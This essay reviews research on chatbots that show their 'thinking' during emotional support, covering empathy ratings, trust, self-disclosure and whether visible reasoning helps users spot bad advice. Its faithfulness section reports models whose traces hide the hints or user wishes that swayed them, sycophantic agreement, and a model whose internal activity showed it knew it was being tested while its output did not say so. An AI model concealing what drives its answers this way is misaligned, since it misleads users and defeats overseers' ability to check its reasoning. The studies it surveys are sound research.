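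Some participants said that seeing the chatbot's thinking made them more willing to act on its advice. One in the emotional group was "willing to accept the suggestion based on the empathy expressed." Another, who saw no thinking, considered the advice good but expected to ignore it out of boredom. A warmer display might have helped that person, but it could presumably also make people more willing to accept bad advice.

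One participant in the expert group made a more worrying comment, saying that seeing the chatbot's thoughts confirmed that its information came from "what it considered reliable sources." The participant had seen no sources. The chatbot mentioned reliable knowledge because the researchers had instructed it to, and at least one reader took that mention as evidence.

Other participants disliked the display. Some in the emotional group called it "patronizing", "weird" or "inauthentic", and one wanted direct answers, "not a pop psych opinion." Several thought a problem with a habit didn't call for so much empathy. In the expert group, some people liked that the chatbot didn't flatter them, while others found it cold. One participant who had written about a loan application said the chatbot explained how to fix the application but never addressed their feelings.

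Both displays also led some people to expect more than they got. One participant read the expert thinking as preparation for a "strategic, personalized response" and was disappointed by the basic advice that followed. Another expected more empathy because the thinking had been so warm. *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* reports a similar problem with labels. In its experiment, people rated a support chatbot labeled as an expert worse than one without that label if its replies were generic.

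More tentative wording may avoid some of this disappointment. *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation* (Göldi and Rietsche, 2024) reports three studies with 280 people in all. When the chatbot presented its reasoning as belief, with phrases such as "I believe that the user stated", participants were more likely to feel that it had behaved as they expected. However, feeling that a chatbot met your expectations is different from trusting it, and these studies were not specifically about emotional support.

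### "That makes me sad"

The other direct experiment used much shorter thoughts in a longer conversation. In *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025) asked 188 people, mostly in Europe, to spend five to ten minutes telling a chatbot about a difficult situation with another person. For each message, the chatbot (GPT-4o-mini) wrote an "inner thought" of at most six words, such as "That makes me sad", followed by a reply of two or three sentences. The researchers instructed it to validate the user's feelings in the replies too.

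In one group of 94 users, the model's thought appeared in a separate field near the box where they typed and stayed there until they sent their next message. In the other group of 94, the model wrote thoughts in the same way, but the software hid them. This is a good design because the thoughts could influence the replies equally in both groups, and only their visibility differed.

The model produced 2,195 thoughts. Most expressed understanding or validation, like "Longing for connection is painful." Many mentioned an emotion, but it wasn't always clear whether the emotion was the user's or the chatbot's. "Feeling overwhelmed and in need of support" reads like a description of the user, while "That makes me feel frustrated" sounds like the chatbot's own reaction.

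People who could see the chatbot's thoughts gave it higher empathy ratings. Schmidmaier and colleagues report a median PETS score of 74.0 with visible thoughts and 64.5 without, an increase of 14.7%. The effect was small (r = 0.17), meaning that a random person from the group with visible thoughts would give a higher score than a random person from the other group about 60 times in 100. Scores were also higher for emotional responsiveness (75.1 versus 66.1) and for understanding and trust (73.8 versus 67.1). The trust result was the weakest of the three (p = 0.046), and the researchers did not correct for running several tests.

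Participants did not talk to the chatbot significantly more when they saw its thoughts. They sent a median of 11 messages, compared with 10 in the other group, and their messages were about the same length. Schmidmaier and colleagues take this to mean that the display improved the experience without disturbing the conversation. These figures are weak evidence about engagement, though, because the researchers told everyone how long to talk and paid them to do it.

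Women, people who used mental health apps and people discussing highly emotional problems all gave higher empathy ratings, but none of these factors significantly changed the effect of displaying the chatbot's thinking. Overall ratings from the 120 participants with some experience of anxiety and the 82 with some experience of depression did not differ significantly from those of other participants. However, the study excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental health condition that was uncontrolled and significantly affected daily life, so it provides little evidence about the users most likely to come to harm.

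Schmidmaier and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how participants understood the thoughts. Some may have believed the chatbot was sad, while others may have treated the thoughts as decoration or stopped reading them after the first few messages. The researchers warn that showing such thoughts could lead people to overestimate the system's emotional intelligence. They recommend language that avoids claiming actual emotional states, although their own example, "That makes me sad", claims one.

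### How much of this is trust?

Only one of the ten PETS statements, "I trusted the chatbot," is about trust. The other three in the understanding-and-trust score are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Neither paper reports the trust statement separately, so the ten-point rise with expert thinking could come mostly from people feeling understood. Oddly, expert thinking did not significantly raise ratings of competence, even though the display presented the chatbot as competent.

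Some of the remaining statements, such as "The chatbot expressed emotions," are close to a check on whether participants had read the display. A person who has just read "That makes me sad" could reasonably agree more strongly with that statement without feeling any closer to the chatbot.

In Cox and colleagues' study, the two groups that saw thinking also watched an animation for five seconds before they got the suggestion, and the control group did not. People may have rated the chatbot higher partly because it seemed to take its time, as several comments suggest. The wait can't explain the whole effect on emotional responsiveness, because both thinking groups had the same wait and the emotional group still scored ten points higher than the expert group. The trust result is less secure, because the expert group had both the thinking and the wait, the control group had neither, and trust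 did not differ significantly between the two thinking groups. A control group that watched the animation without any text would have separated the effect of the wait from the effect of the thinking.

Waiting is a less likely explanation in Schmidmaier and colleagues' experiment, because the thoughts delayed the reply by only about one second and both groups saw a pulsating icon.

The scores also suggest that what the chatbot says may matter more than whether it shows its thoughts. Schmidmaier's participants gave a median empathy score of 64.5 even when they saw no thoughts, while the average in Cox's emotional group was 55.6. The experiments differed in participants and conversation length, so the comparison is rough. But Schmidmaier's chatbot validated people's feelings in its replies, while Cox's gave a single, fairly neutral suggestion.

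Both experiments ended within minutes, and neither team checked later whether anyone had followed the advice or felt better. Cox and colleagues measured only stated intention, by asking participants how the reply affected their willingness to follow the suggestion. People who use chatbots for months have other reasons to trust them. *Generative Confidants* (2026) drew on diaries, chat transcripts and interviews with 24 frequent users of AI for emotional support. These users came to trust the AI by checking whether its content was credible, learning how to shape its responses and forming their own ideas of how it worked. A participant who receives two suggestions from an unfamiliar chatbot can do little of this.

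Results from American and European participants may not carry over to other countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people. Overall, a more humanlike design made people rate the chatbot as more humanlike, but the effect was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan. The design did not significantly change how competent people thought the chatbot was.

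Even if the displays raised trust, the increase was not due to better advice. Neither experiment measured whether people had trusted the chatbot too little or too much to begin with.

### Chatbots that confide in users

Before chatbots commonly displayed thoughts, researchers had tested ones that talked about their own feelings or experiences. This work grew out of studies of what users themselves disclose. In an experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), 98 people used an online chat platform. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* reports that some participants believed their partner was a person and others believed it was a chatbot. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that those who disclosed to a chatbot benefited as much emotionally and psychologically as those who disclosed to a human, and that talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. The study shows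 that people can benefit from confiding in what they believe is a chatbot, but not that the chatbot should confide in them.

In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2020), a chatbot that disclosed things about itself led users to disclose more about sensitive topics and to find the conversation more intimate, according to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026). *When AI chatbots understand emotions* describes a study in which users trusted a chatbot more when it disclosed first, apparently because it seemed more human.

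Telling a chatbot more also carries a privacy risk, however. Many users believe that health privacy law protects what they tell a chatbot, but the American law doesn't cover most platforms, and companies may use the conversations to train their models. One of Cox's participants said the emotional thinking "let me be more open with it." Someone who opens up because the display is reassuring may reveal more than they would if they knew where the text might end up.

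A chatbot's disclosures about itself don't seem to replace support. Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, found that a chatbot or a person could ease people's worry by combining support with self-disclosure. A chatbot that only talked about itself reduced stress less than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all. Similarly, therapists return the focus to the client after disclosing something personal.

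The newest experiment found that the effect depends on how the chatbot looks. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 Korean university students a short session with Cure, a scripted AI counselor. Cure covered academic stress, relationships and time management, and students answered by choosing prewritten replies. Three versions of Cure gave equivalent information about each topic. One presented it as fact, and another described a painful experience that someone else had recounted during Cure's counseling work (low disclosure). The third described the experience as Cure's own and expressed negative feelings about it (high disclosure). Cure's picture was a photograph of a woman for about half the students and a faceless robotic device for the rest.

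With the robotic picture, students felt closest to Cure at low disclosure, where intimacy averaged 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.25 at no disclosure and 3.45 at high disclosure. With the photograph, intimacy rose with each level of disclosure, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11. Jang and colleagues think people don't expect machines to feel, so a robot that describes its own pain clashes with their beliefs about robots. Students did not, however, rate the deep disclosures as more inappropriate than the others.

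The trust results bear more directly on displayed thinking because Jang and colleagues asked specifically about Cure's ability as a counselor. Among students who saw the photograph, trust averaged 3.19 with no disclosure and 4.26 with high disclosure. These students trusted Cure's professional ability more when it told them about a painful experience it had never had, even though they received equivalent information. With the robotic picture, trust was 4.12 with no disclosure, 4.37 with low disclosure and 3.60 with high disclosure, but no pairwise difference was significant after correction.

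We should be somewhat cautious about the peak at low disclosure. Jang and colleagues removed 21 people from the low-disclosure group with the robotic picture, leaving 31, because an unusual number of responses had arrived within a short time and differed from the rest of the sample. They had not registered their plan in advance, though they report a separate analysis that includes the removed responses. They also didn't test a chatbot without a picture, which is how most people use ChatGPT or DeepSeek. We can't tell whether people would respond to "That makes me sad" from a text-only chatbot as they would if it came from one pictured as a robot or a woman.

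### When empathy sounds fake

Some of Cox's participants called the emotional thinking inauthentic. In *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (2024), Seitz measured that reaction in three experiments. In the first, 355 people imagined having chest pain and consulted a scripted medical chatbot. All but one version of the chatbot expressed empathy, with lines such as "I can well understand your concerns", "I am sorry to hear that" or "I will give my best to help you."

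All three kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer but less authentic. On a seven-point scale, authenticity fell from 5.45 without empathy to 4.42 when the chatbot claimed to understand, 4.55 when it said it was sorry and 4.90 when it offered to help. Participants who found the chatbot warmer or more authentic trusted it more. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in trust.

In the second experiment, 345 people used a version of the chatbot with a man's name and a photograph of a physician. Claims of understanding and sympathy still made it seem less authentic, but offers of help no longer did. In the third experiment, 361 people watched a recorded text conversation that they believed was with a human physician. The same expressions of empathy did not make the physician seem less authentic. Seitz concludes that expressions of feeling seem fake when they come from a machine.

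Seitz argues that the loss of authenticity offsets the trust gained through warmth. The third experiment makes that explanation less convincing, because the physician seemed warmer and no less authentic, yet empathy still did not significantly raise trust overall. Warmth may matter less to trust in a medical setting than the statistical model implies, or the experiments may have been too small to detect an effect.

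These results fit Cox and colleagues' fairly well. Emotional thinking made their chatbot seem warmer without significantly raising the understanding-and-trust score, while Schmidmaier and colleagues found a small rise in that score. Seitz's results suggest that a statement of aims may sound less fake than a claim to feel something, since an offer to help lowered the chatbot's perceived authenticity less than a claim to understand did. None of these studies compared "I want to help" with "That makes me sad" in a thinking pane, so this remains an inference.

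*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) examined more than 2,000 interactions with 115 participants. Participants generally trusted warmer chatbots more, but very friendly chatbots that lacked competence seemed less human and more frustrating.

### People who read DeepSeek's thinking

The BBC's *'DeepSeek moved me to tears'* quotes a woman from Hubei province who had asked DeepSeek whether she shared too much with her family and friends. "When I read its thought process, I felt so moved that I cried," she wrote on the Chinese social media app RedNote.

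The trace suggested that she might see herself as an over-sharer because of a deep desire for approval. It also contained a note that the response should "offer practical advice while being empathetic", which could include "affirming the user's sense of self-awareness." The reply affirmed her self-awareness and gave her a step-by-step way to decide whether anything needed to change.

The user saw care in the process and said that DeepSeek "really tries to understand your question." Its remark about approval interpreted her character from what she had typed, much as a therapist's formulation would. She welcomed the remark, though a skeptical reader might see it as a plan to flatter her. Another user quoted by the BBC called the thought process "beautiful" and did not care at all about the privacy concerns.

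SHINE's *AI as an emotional band-aid* reports that users praise DeepSeek's visible thinking as compassionate and non-judgmental. Du, a 31-year-old who asked it about her harsh boss, said, "Though not always accurate, it tries hard." Like Cox's participants, she gave the chatbot credit for effort. Sophie Wang, who works in the media in Shanghai, noticed that in long conversations DeepSeek often recommended stainless-steel jewelry as protection against negative energy, but she still regarded it as a "mental band-aid." Neither woman said whether the visible thinking had affected her opinion.

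The appeal of the trace is hard to separate from the appeal of the writing. Holly Wang, a 28-year-old who used DeepSeek for nightly "therapy sessions", teared up at one of its replies and thought it wrote better than other Chinese chatbots. Journalists also look for striking stories, and someone who found the trace cold or intrusive may have stopped using the app. These accounts show that a real trace can move people deeply, but not how often it does, or whether those people trusted DeepSeek more than they would have if they'd seen only its replies.

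## Does the displayed text give the real reasons for the reply?

The woman who cried over DeepSeek's thought process took it as a sign that the system really tried to understand her question. *Faithfulness* is how far the visible reasoning reports what actually produced the reply. Faithful reasoning can still lead to bad advice. For example, a trace that reads "User wants to hear they were right, so agree" might accurately report why the model agreed.

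The displayed text can differ from the real reasons in three ways. Something may influence the reply without appearing in the reasoning trace. A summary may leave out part of the trace. Or a developer may have had a model write text that looks like thinking but was never a trace.

### How researchers test a trace

Researchers usually test whether a reasoning trace gives the real reasons for a reply by changing one thing in the input, seeing whether the reply changes, and then checking whether the trace mentions that thing.

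Suppose a user writes, "I snapped at my partner for coming home late. What should I do?" The chatbot suggests a short apology. A tester then sends the same message but adds, "I really need to hear that I was right." This time the chatbot calls the anger understandable and suggests waiting for the partner to apologize. Its trace reads, "Partner came home late. Lateness can feel disrespectful. The user stood up for themselves. Suggest waiting."

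The trace gives the partner's lateness as the reason, but the partner was just as late in the first message, so the lateness can't explain why the advice changed. The only new information was the user's wish, which doesn't appear in the trace. By this test the trace is unfaithful, even though everything in it may be true.

A single pair of replies proves little, because a model's wording is partly random. Suppose the chatbot suggests an apology in 90 of 100 runs without the wish and in 40 of 100 runs with it. Of the 60 replies that omit the apology when the wish is present, about 10 would have omitted it anyway, so the wish changed about 50. If the wish appears in 15 of those 60 reasoning traces, the traces disclose its influence in at most 15 of the roughly 50 replies it changed, or 30%.

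The test detects only influences the tester thought of. A trace could include the wish and still omit a guess about the user's age that also shaped the advice.

Other researchers alter the trace instead of the input. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after half its reasoning is removed, that half probably had little effect on the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Claude models, the answer's dependence on the trace varied considerably by task.

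### What the tests have found

Turpin and colleagues (2023) established the method of planting an influence in a prompt. They added biases, such as an answer attributed to an expert, which shifted the models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions given to two reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, its influence was stated in the trace only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

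Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. With the five text hints, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model judged that 69.7% of the reasoning traces from those cases acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the influence more often.

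| What the hint claimed | Swayed answers whose trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

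The two lowest rates involve social pressure, which is common in counseling. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may blame the user's partner again mainly because it did so last week, while its trace reads like a fresh judgment. Young used exam questions with correct answers, so this is an inference. An expert's opinion is also a different kind of pressure from a user's wish to be right.

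The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference.

For the professor hint, a second method that looked first for telltale words counted 97.3% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, compared with the judge's 53.9%. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it, so many traces probably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. In counseling, a similar trace would begin "User wants reassurance" and then build a case against the partner as if that wish had played no part.

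*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined sycophancy in models that process images as well as text. The reasoning and the answer were nearly always both sycophantic or both not, with an average gap of 1.39% after one message and 0.77% over several. So a reader would seldom see a sound trace above a sycophantic reply. But the study counted any such match as faithful reasoning. The trace about the late partner could count as faithful because both it and the reply take the user's side, even though the trace never mentions the wish that decided the reply.

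Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers that models reached through a blatantly illogical step they didn't acknowledge. When the models graded their own reasoning in a separate chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could detect the errors it had originally passed over. It marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its questions where a human had confirmed the error. Qwen 72B, a weaker model, did so in 3 of 10.

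### How far developers can look inside a model

Developers can't simply look up a model's real reasons for a reply. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding their mechanisms because this had proven difficult. The team now favors work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

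Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps in its trace. If other new models are similar, Young's rates may be too favorable to them.

Researchers have partial methods for checking this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

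The method also produces descriptions of user traits, such as gender or occupation, that a model could infer from context. An AI counselor's reply might therefore reflect a guess about the user that doesn't appear in the trace. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

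### What a summary leaves out

People who use Claude or ChatGPT usually see at most a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out a reason that the trace includes. Even if the trace about the late partner mentions the user's wish to be right, the summary might read, "Thinking about the argument. Considering who should apologize first." That summary is accurate but omits the decisive reason.

The closest measurement compares traces with replies, not with summaries. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, searching the trace and the reply for words linked to the hint, such as "professor." These words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the reply in 0.5%, in both in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. The trace-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and was 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The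 professor's opinion was the hint most likely to appear in both places, at 58.8%.

These omissions don't necessarily mean the models hid anything. Traces often run to hundreds or thousands of words, so a keyword has more chances to appear there than in the reply, and the models were asked to choose an answer, not to list what influenced it. Young hypothesizes that training which rewards only correct answers may teach models to leave suspicious-looking material out of the reply.

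A summary is supposed to describe the trace, so it may leave out far less of it than a reply does. The companies that produce summaries have both the trace and the summary, and could measure how much is left out.

### Thinking written to order

In the two experiments with supportive chatbots, the displayed text was written to look like thinking. Cox and colleagues used one prompt to get a "reasoning statement" about the chatbot's values and another to get the advice. Deleting the displayed text would not have changed how the chatbot produced its advice.

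In pilot tests, the expert version of the thinking sometimes sounded sympathetic, so the researchers added an instruction to leave out empathy and reassurance. Participants who found the expert chatbot cold were reacting at least partly to text that the researchers had deliberately made cold.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that displayed thinking may be "a communicative layer rather than a literal representation of computation." Their own displays fit that description, since neither version included any information about how the chatbot wrote its advice.

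In the experiment by Schmidmaier and colleagues, the thoughts were more closely connected to the reply because the model wrote them first, so they could influence it. However, the prompt asked for a first-person reaction to every message and gave "That makes me sad" as an example, so a feeling in the text showed only that the model had followed its instructions.

The paper nevertheless describes the display as showing "internal system states." The model also did not always write the messages as private thoughts, since 11.4% of them addressed the user directly.

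### When an unfaithful explanation is still useful

An explanation can give a sound reason for following a suggestion even if it misrepresents where the suggestion came from. A chatbot may suggest small outings mainly because similar advice is common in its training data, but the user can still test the reason it gives. Similarly, a therapist may recommend an exercise mostly out of habit and still give the client a sound reason for doing it, which the client can test.

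Users can test an explanation for themselves when it makes a claim about the world or their own life and the test is fairly safe. Someone who tries going on outings can stop after two dull weeks, but someone who tests a chatbot's reason for stopping a medication may become seriously ill before learning that it was wrong.

Checking an explanation's statements helps less when the explanation is selective. The user with the late partner could check every statement in the trace and confirm that the partner was late and that lateness can feel disrespectful. But they wouldn't learn that the trace left out the harm done by snapping, or that their wish to be right had affected which facts it included. If that wish had appeared in the trace, the user might have thought to ask for the other side of the argument. Faithfulness therefore matters most when there is a plausible case for either answer, as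 in many quarrels between partners.

### Claims of care, effort and expertise

A chatbot might display the thought "I want to help this person feel less alone." Its developer could truthfully say, "We designed this chatbot to respond supportively," but the first-person wording makes the chatbot sound personally concerned about the user. Users who believe it is concerned may confide more or follow its advice more readily, although nobody has shown that it is.

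Displays can also exaggerate effort, as the fixed pause in Cox's experiment did, and real traces can create a similar impression. In his second paper, Young cites experiments by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often settle on an answer early and then continue to write out reasoning. A user watching a long trace may be reading text written after the answer was fixed.

Length isn't a sign of faithfulness either. In Chen's tests, unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, while Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across the 12 models.

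Claims of expertise are easier to check in principle, because a user can look up a study if the chatbot names it. Cox's expert display appealed to the authority of research but named no studies, so users had no way to check whether the research supported the advice.

Displays like "That makes me sad" can reasonably be defended as social signals. Schmidmaier and colleagues compare them to the nonverbal cues that people use to show attention and understanding. People don't expect a nod to explain how the listener will choose their next words, and a text chatbot has few other ways to show that it has registered a message. But this defense depends on users also treating the text as a social signal, and the researchers don't know whether their participants did. They recommend that designers present the display as a design feature, not as evidence that the system is conscious.

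A developer could add a short label to the displayed text, such as "The chatbot writes these messages to show support. They don't explain its advice." Neither experiment tested such a label, but if the higher empathy ratings disappeared once users read one, that would suggest the ratings had depended on a misunderstanding.

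## Does seeing the reasoning help people notice bad advice?

Even a faithful trace helps people judge advice only if they notice where the reasoning goes wrong and then rely on the advice less. Researchers have tested whether people do this in tasks involving job applicants, exam problems, loan applications and factual questions. None of these experiments involved emotional support, so applying the results to counseling is an inference.

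People who see an AI's reasoning usually accept more of its advice. Whether they also accept more bad advice seems to depend on the kind of explanation and on how much they already know about the subject.

### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants could use ten past decisions to work out what kind of candidate the company hired. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

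After 20 candidates, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had more weight than education or experience in the formula that determined the correct answers. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this score, so they had good reason to overrule the AI more often from then on.

One group saw no reasoning, only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another saw one paragraph of reasoning before the recommendation, and a third saw three paragraphs.

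| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, before the extra score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra score (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups made better decisions and agreed with the AI less once they had the extra score, which only they knew. But the two groups that saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often than the group that didn't, and their decisions improved significantly less (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and 0.002 for extensive). Agreement was about the same with one paragraph of reasoning as with three, so shortening the reasoning didn't solve the problem.

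The 3.2-point shortfall probably overstates the damage. Chen, Gao and Liang report that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when following the AI was usually wise. A group that starts out more accurate has less to gain, so part of the shortfall comes from better early decisions rather than worse later ones. They also use "trust" to mean agreement with the AI, which is a measure of reliance.

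The researchers also had a model rewrite the original reasoning before it was displayed. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons that supported the final decision, so any doubts in the original were unlikely to remain. The results therefore apply better to polished summaries than to the full traces that DeepSeek displays.

### How far this applies to a user's own life

Everyone who consults an AI counselor knows things it doesn't. Suppose a chatbot suggests that the user who snapped at their partner apologize in a letter, and its visible reasoning is that writing gives both people time to calm down. The user knows their partner finds letters cold but hasn't told the chatbot. Judging by the hiring results, a tidy argument for the letter would lead some users to set aside what they know.

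Unlike the people in the experiment, the user could tell the chatbot about the letters, but an explanation may make them less likely to. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who got a correct answer without sources wanted to ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time when the answer came without an explanation and 28.2% of the time when it came with one. A convincing explanation from the chatbot could likewise end the conversation before the user mentions the letters.

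Private knowledge is also less dependable in a quarrel than in the hiring task, where the personality score was accurate by design. Someone who is sure that their partner despises them may be drawing on years of experience or on a week of low mood. If it's the low mood, they might do better to give more weight to the chatbot's view. Chen, Gao and Liang also told people exactly what information the AI lacked, whereas a chatbot user has to notice what is missing.

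### Right and wrong answers

To find out whether people notice bad advice, researchers need to measure how often people accept right answers and, separately, how often they accept wrong ones. Kim and colleagues did this with 308 American adults, who each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

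In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants could follow an argument about the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

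| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
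| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Kim's experiment, people without any help accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by under 5, so average accuracy across the two rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. Showing sources without explanations raised it to 52.6%, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

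Palod and colleagues found that showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that traces lead people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. They also describe the arguments for and against as the only display that both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but summaries did too, by smaller margins. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

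People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Muddled traces may have helped by making people more wary of the answers.

These results are more favorable to visible reasoning than those of the hiring experiment, perhaps because the participants differed in what they already knew. People who can't solve a physics problem lose little by deferring to an argument about it, whereas the hiring managers set aside useful knowledge of their own. Both situations can apply to a person in distress, who may know less than the chatbot about how to treat panic attacks but far more about their own marriage.

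### When the explanation is a conversation

An experiment on conversational explanations is especially relevant here because people talk to an AI counselor. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people assessed ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Other groups could also explore the reasons for it, such as which facts counted most or what change would have reversed the advice, using a dashboard, a scripted chat or a freer chat run by GPT-4.

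The researchers scored how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI advised the wrong one, with 1 meaning always. The average was 0.57 for advice alone, 0.29 with the dashboard, 0.23 with the scripted chat, and 0.11 when people could question GPT-4, a fluent chatbot, about the advice.

Explanations also helped some people correct their mistakes. People who started with the wrong answer switched to correct advice more often with the scripted chat (0.60) than with advice alone (0.35). The benefits and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy stayed between 62% and 67%, with no significant differences among the groups.

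He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something much better than they do. The GPT-4 group's results fit this description. Its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those who saw only advice, yet the factors they named as important matched the AI's actual ones less well than those named by any other group that saw explanations.

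The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applications, so the scores come from few cases. GPT-4 was also explaining a statistical model's prediction rather than its own advice. An AI counselor explaining why it thinks a user should apologize would probably be at least as persuasive, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Searching for the error

People in these experiments had to decide whether to accept an answer. Other researchers have planted errors in the reasoning itself and asked people to find them.

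Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people written reasoning in six formats, on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some of the texts contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound texts. When the text laid out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported one in 19.2% of the sound texts.

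More people preferred the format with the plan than any other. In a survey afterwards, people most often chose a format that splits the problem into smaller questions as the best for critical evaluation. They found 90.5% of the errors in that format, but their false alarm rate was also highest there (20.8%). Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 50 judgments, so the exact ranking of the formats is uncertain. Still, what people liked differed from what helped them, which is a reason not to choose a display by asking users which they prefer.

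The texts averaged about four steps, and people knew they should look for mistakes. Real traces can be far longer. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool for traces that range from dozens of steps to over a hundred. They first surveyed nine experienced users. Many described long traces as repetitive and badly organized, and several couldn't work out which earlier statements a conclusion rested on. Someone who is tired and upset after a fight is unlikely to understand a trace better than these users did.

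*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to counseling in subject matter. Each of the 800 participants read one piece of an AI's reasoning about whether something in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Like many questions about relationships, these moral questions have no answer that a reader can look up.

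| What the researchers did to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Left it sound | 15.5% |
| Removed an important step or fact | 39.4% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |
| Added an invented detail | 66.3% |

People caught most contradictions and inventions but missed most omissions. Some may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. But omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning that six AI models produced without planted errors.

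Omissions are also likely in a counselor's reasoning, because the user has told only one side of the story. The trace about the late partner, for example, left out the harm done by snapping. Based on these figures, most readers wouldn't notice that omission.

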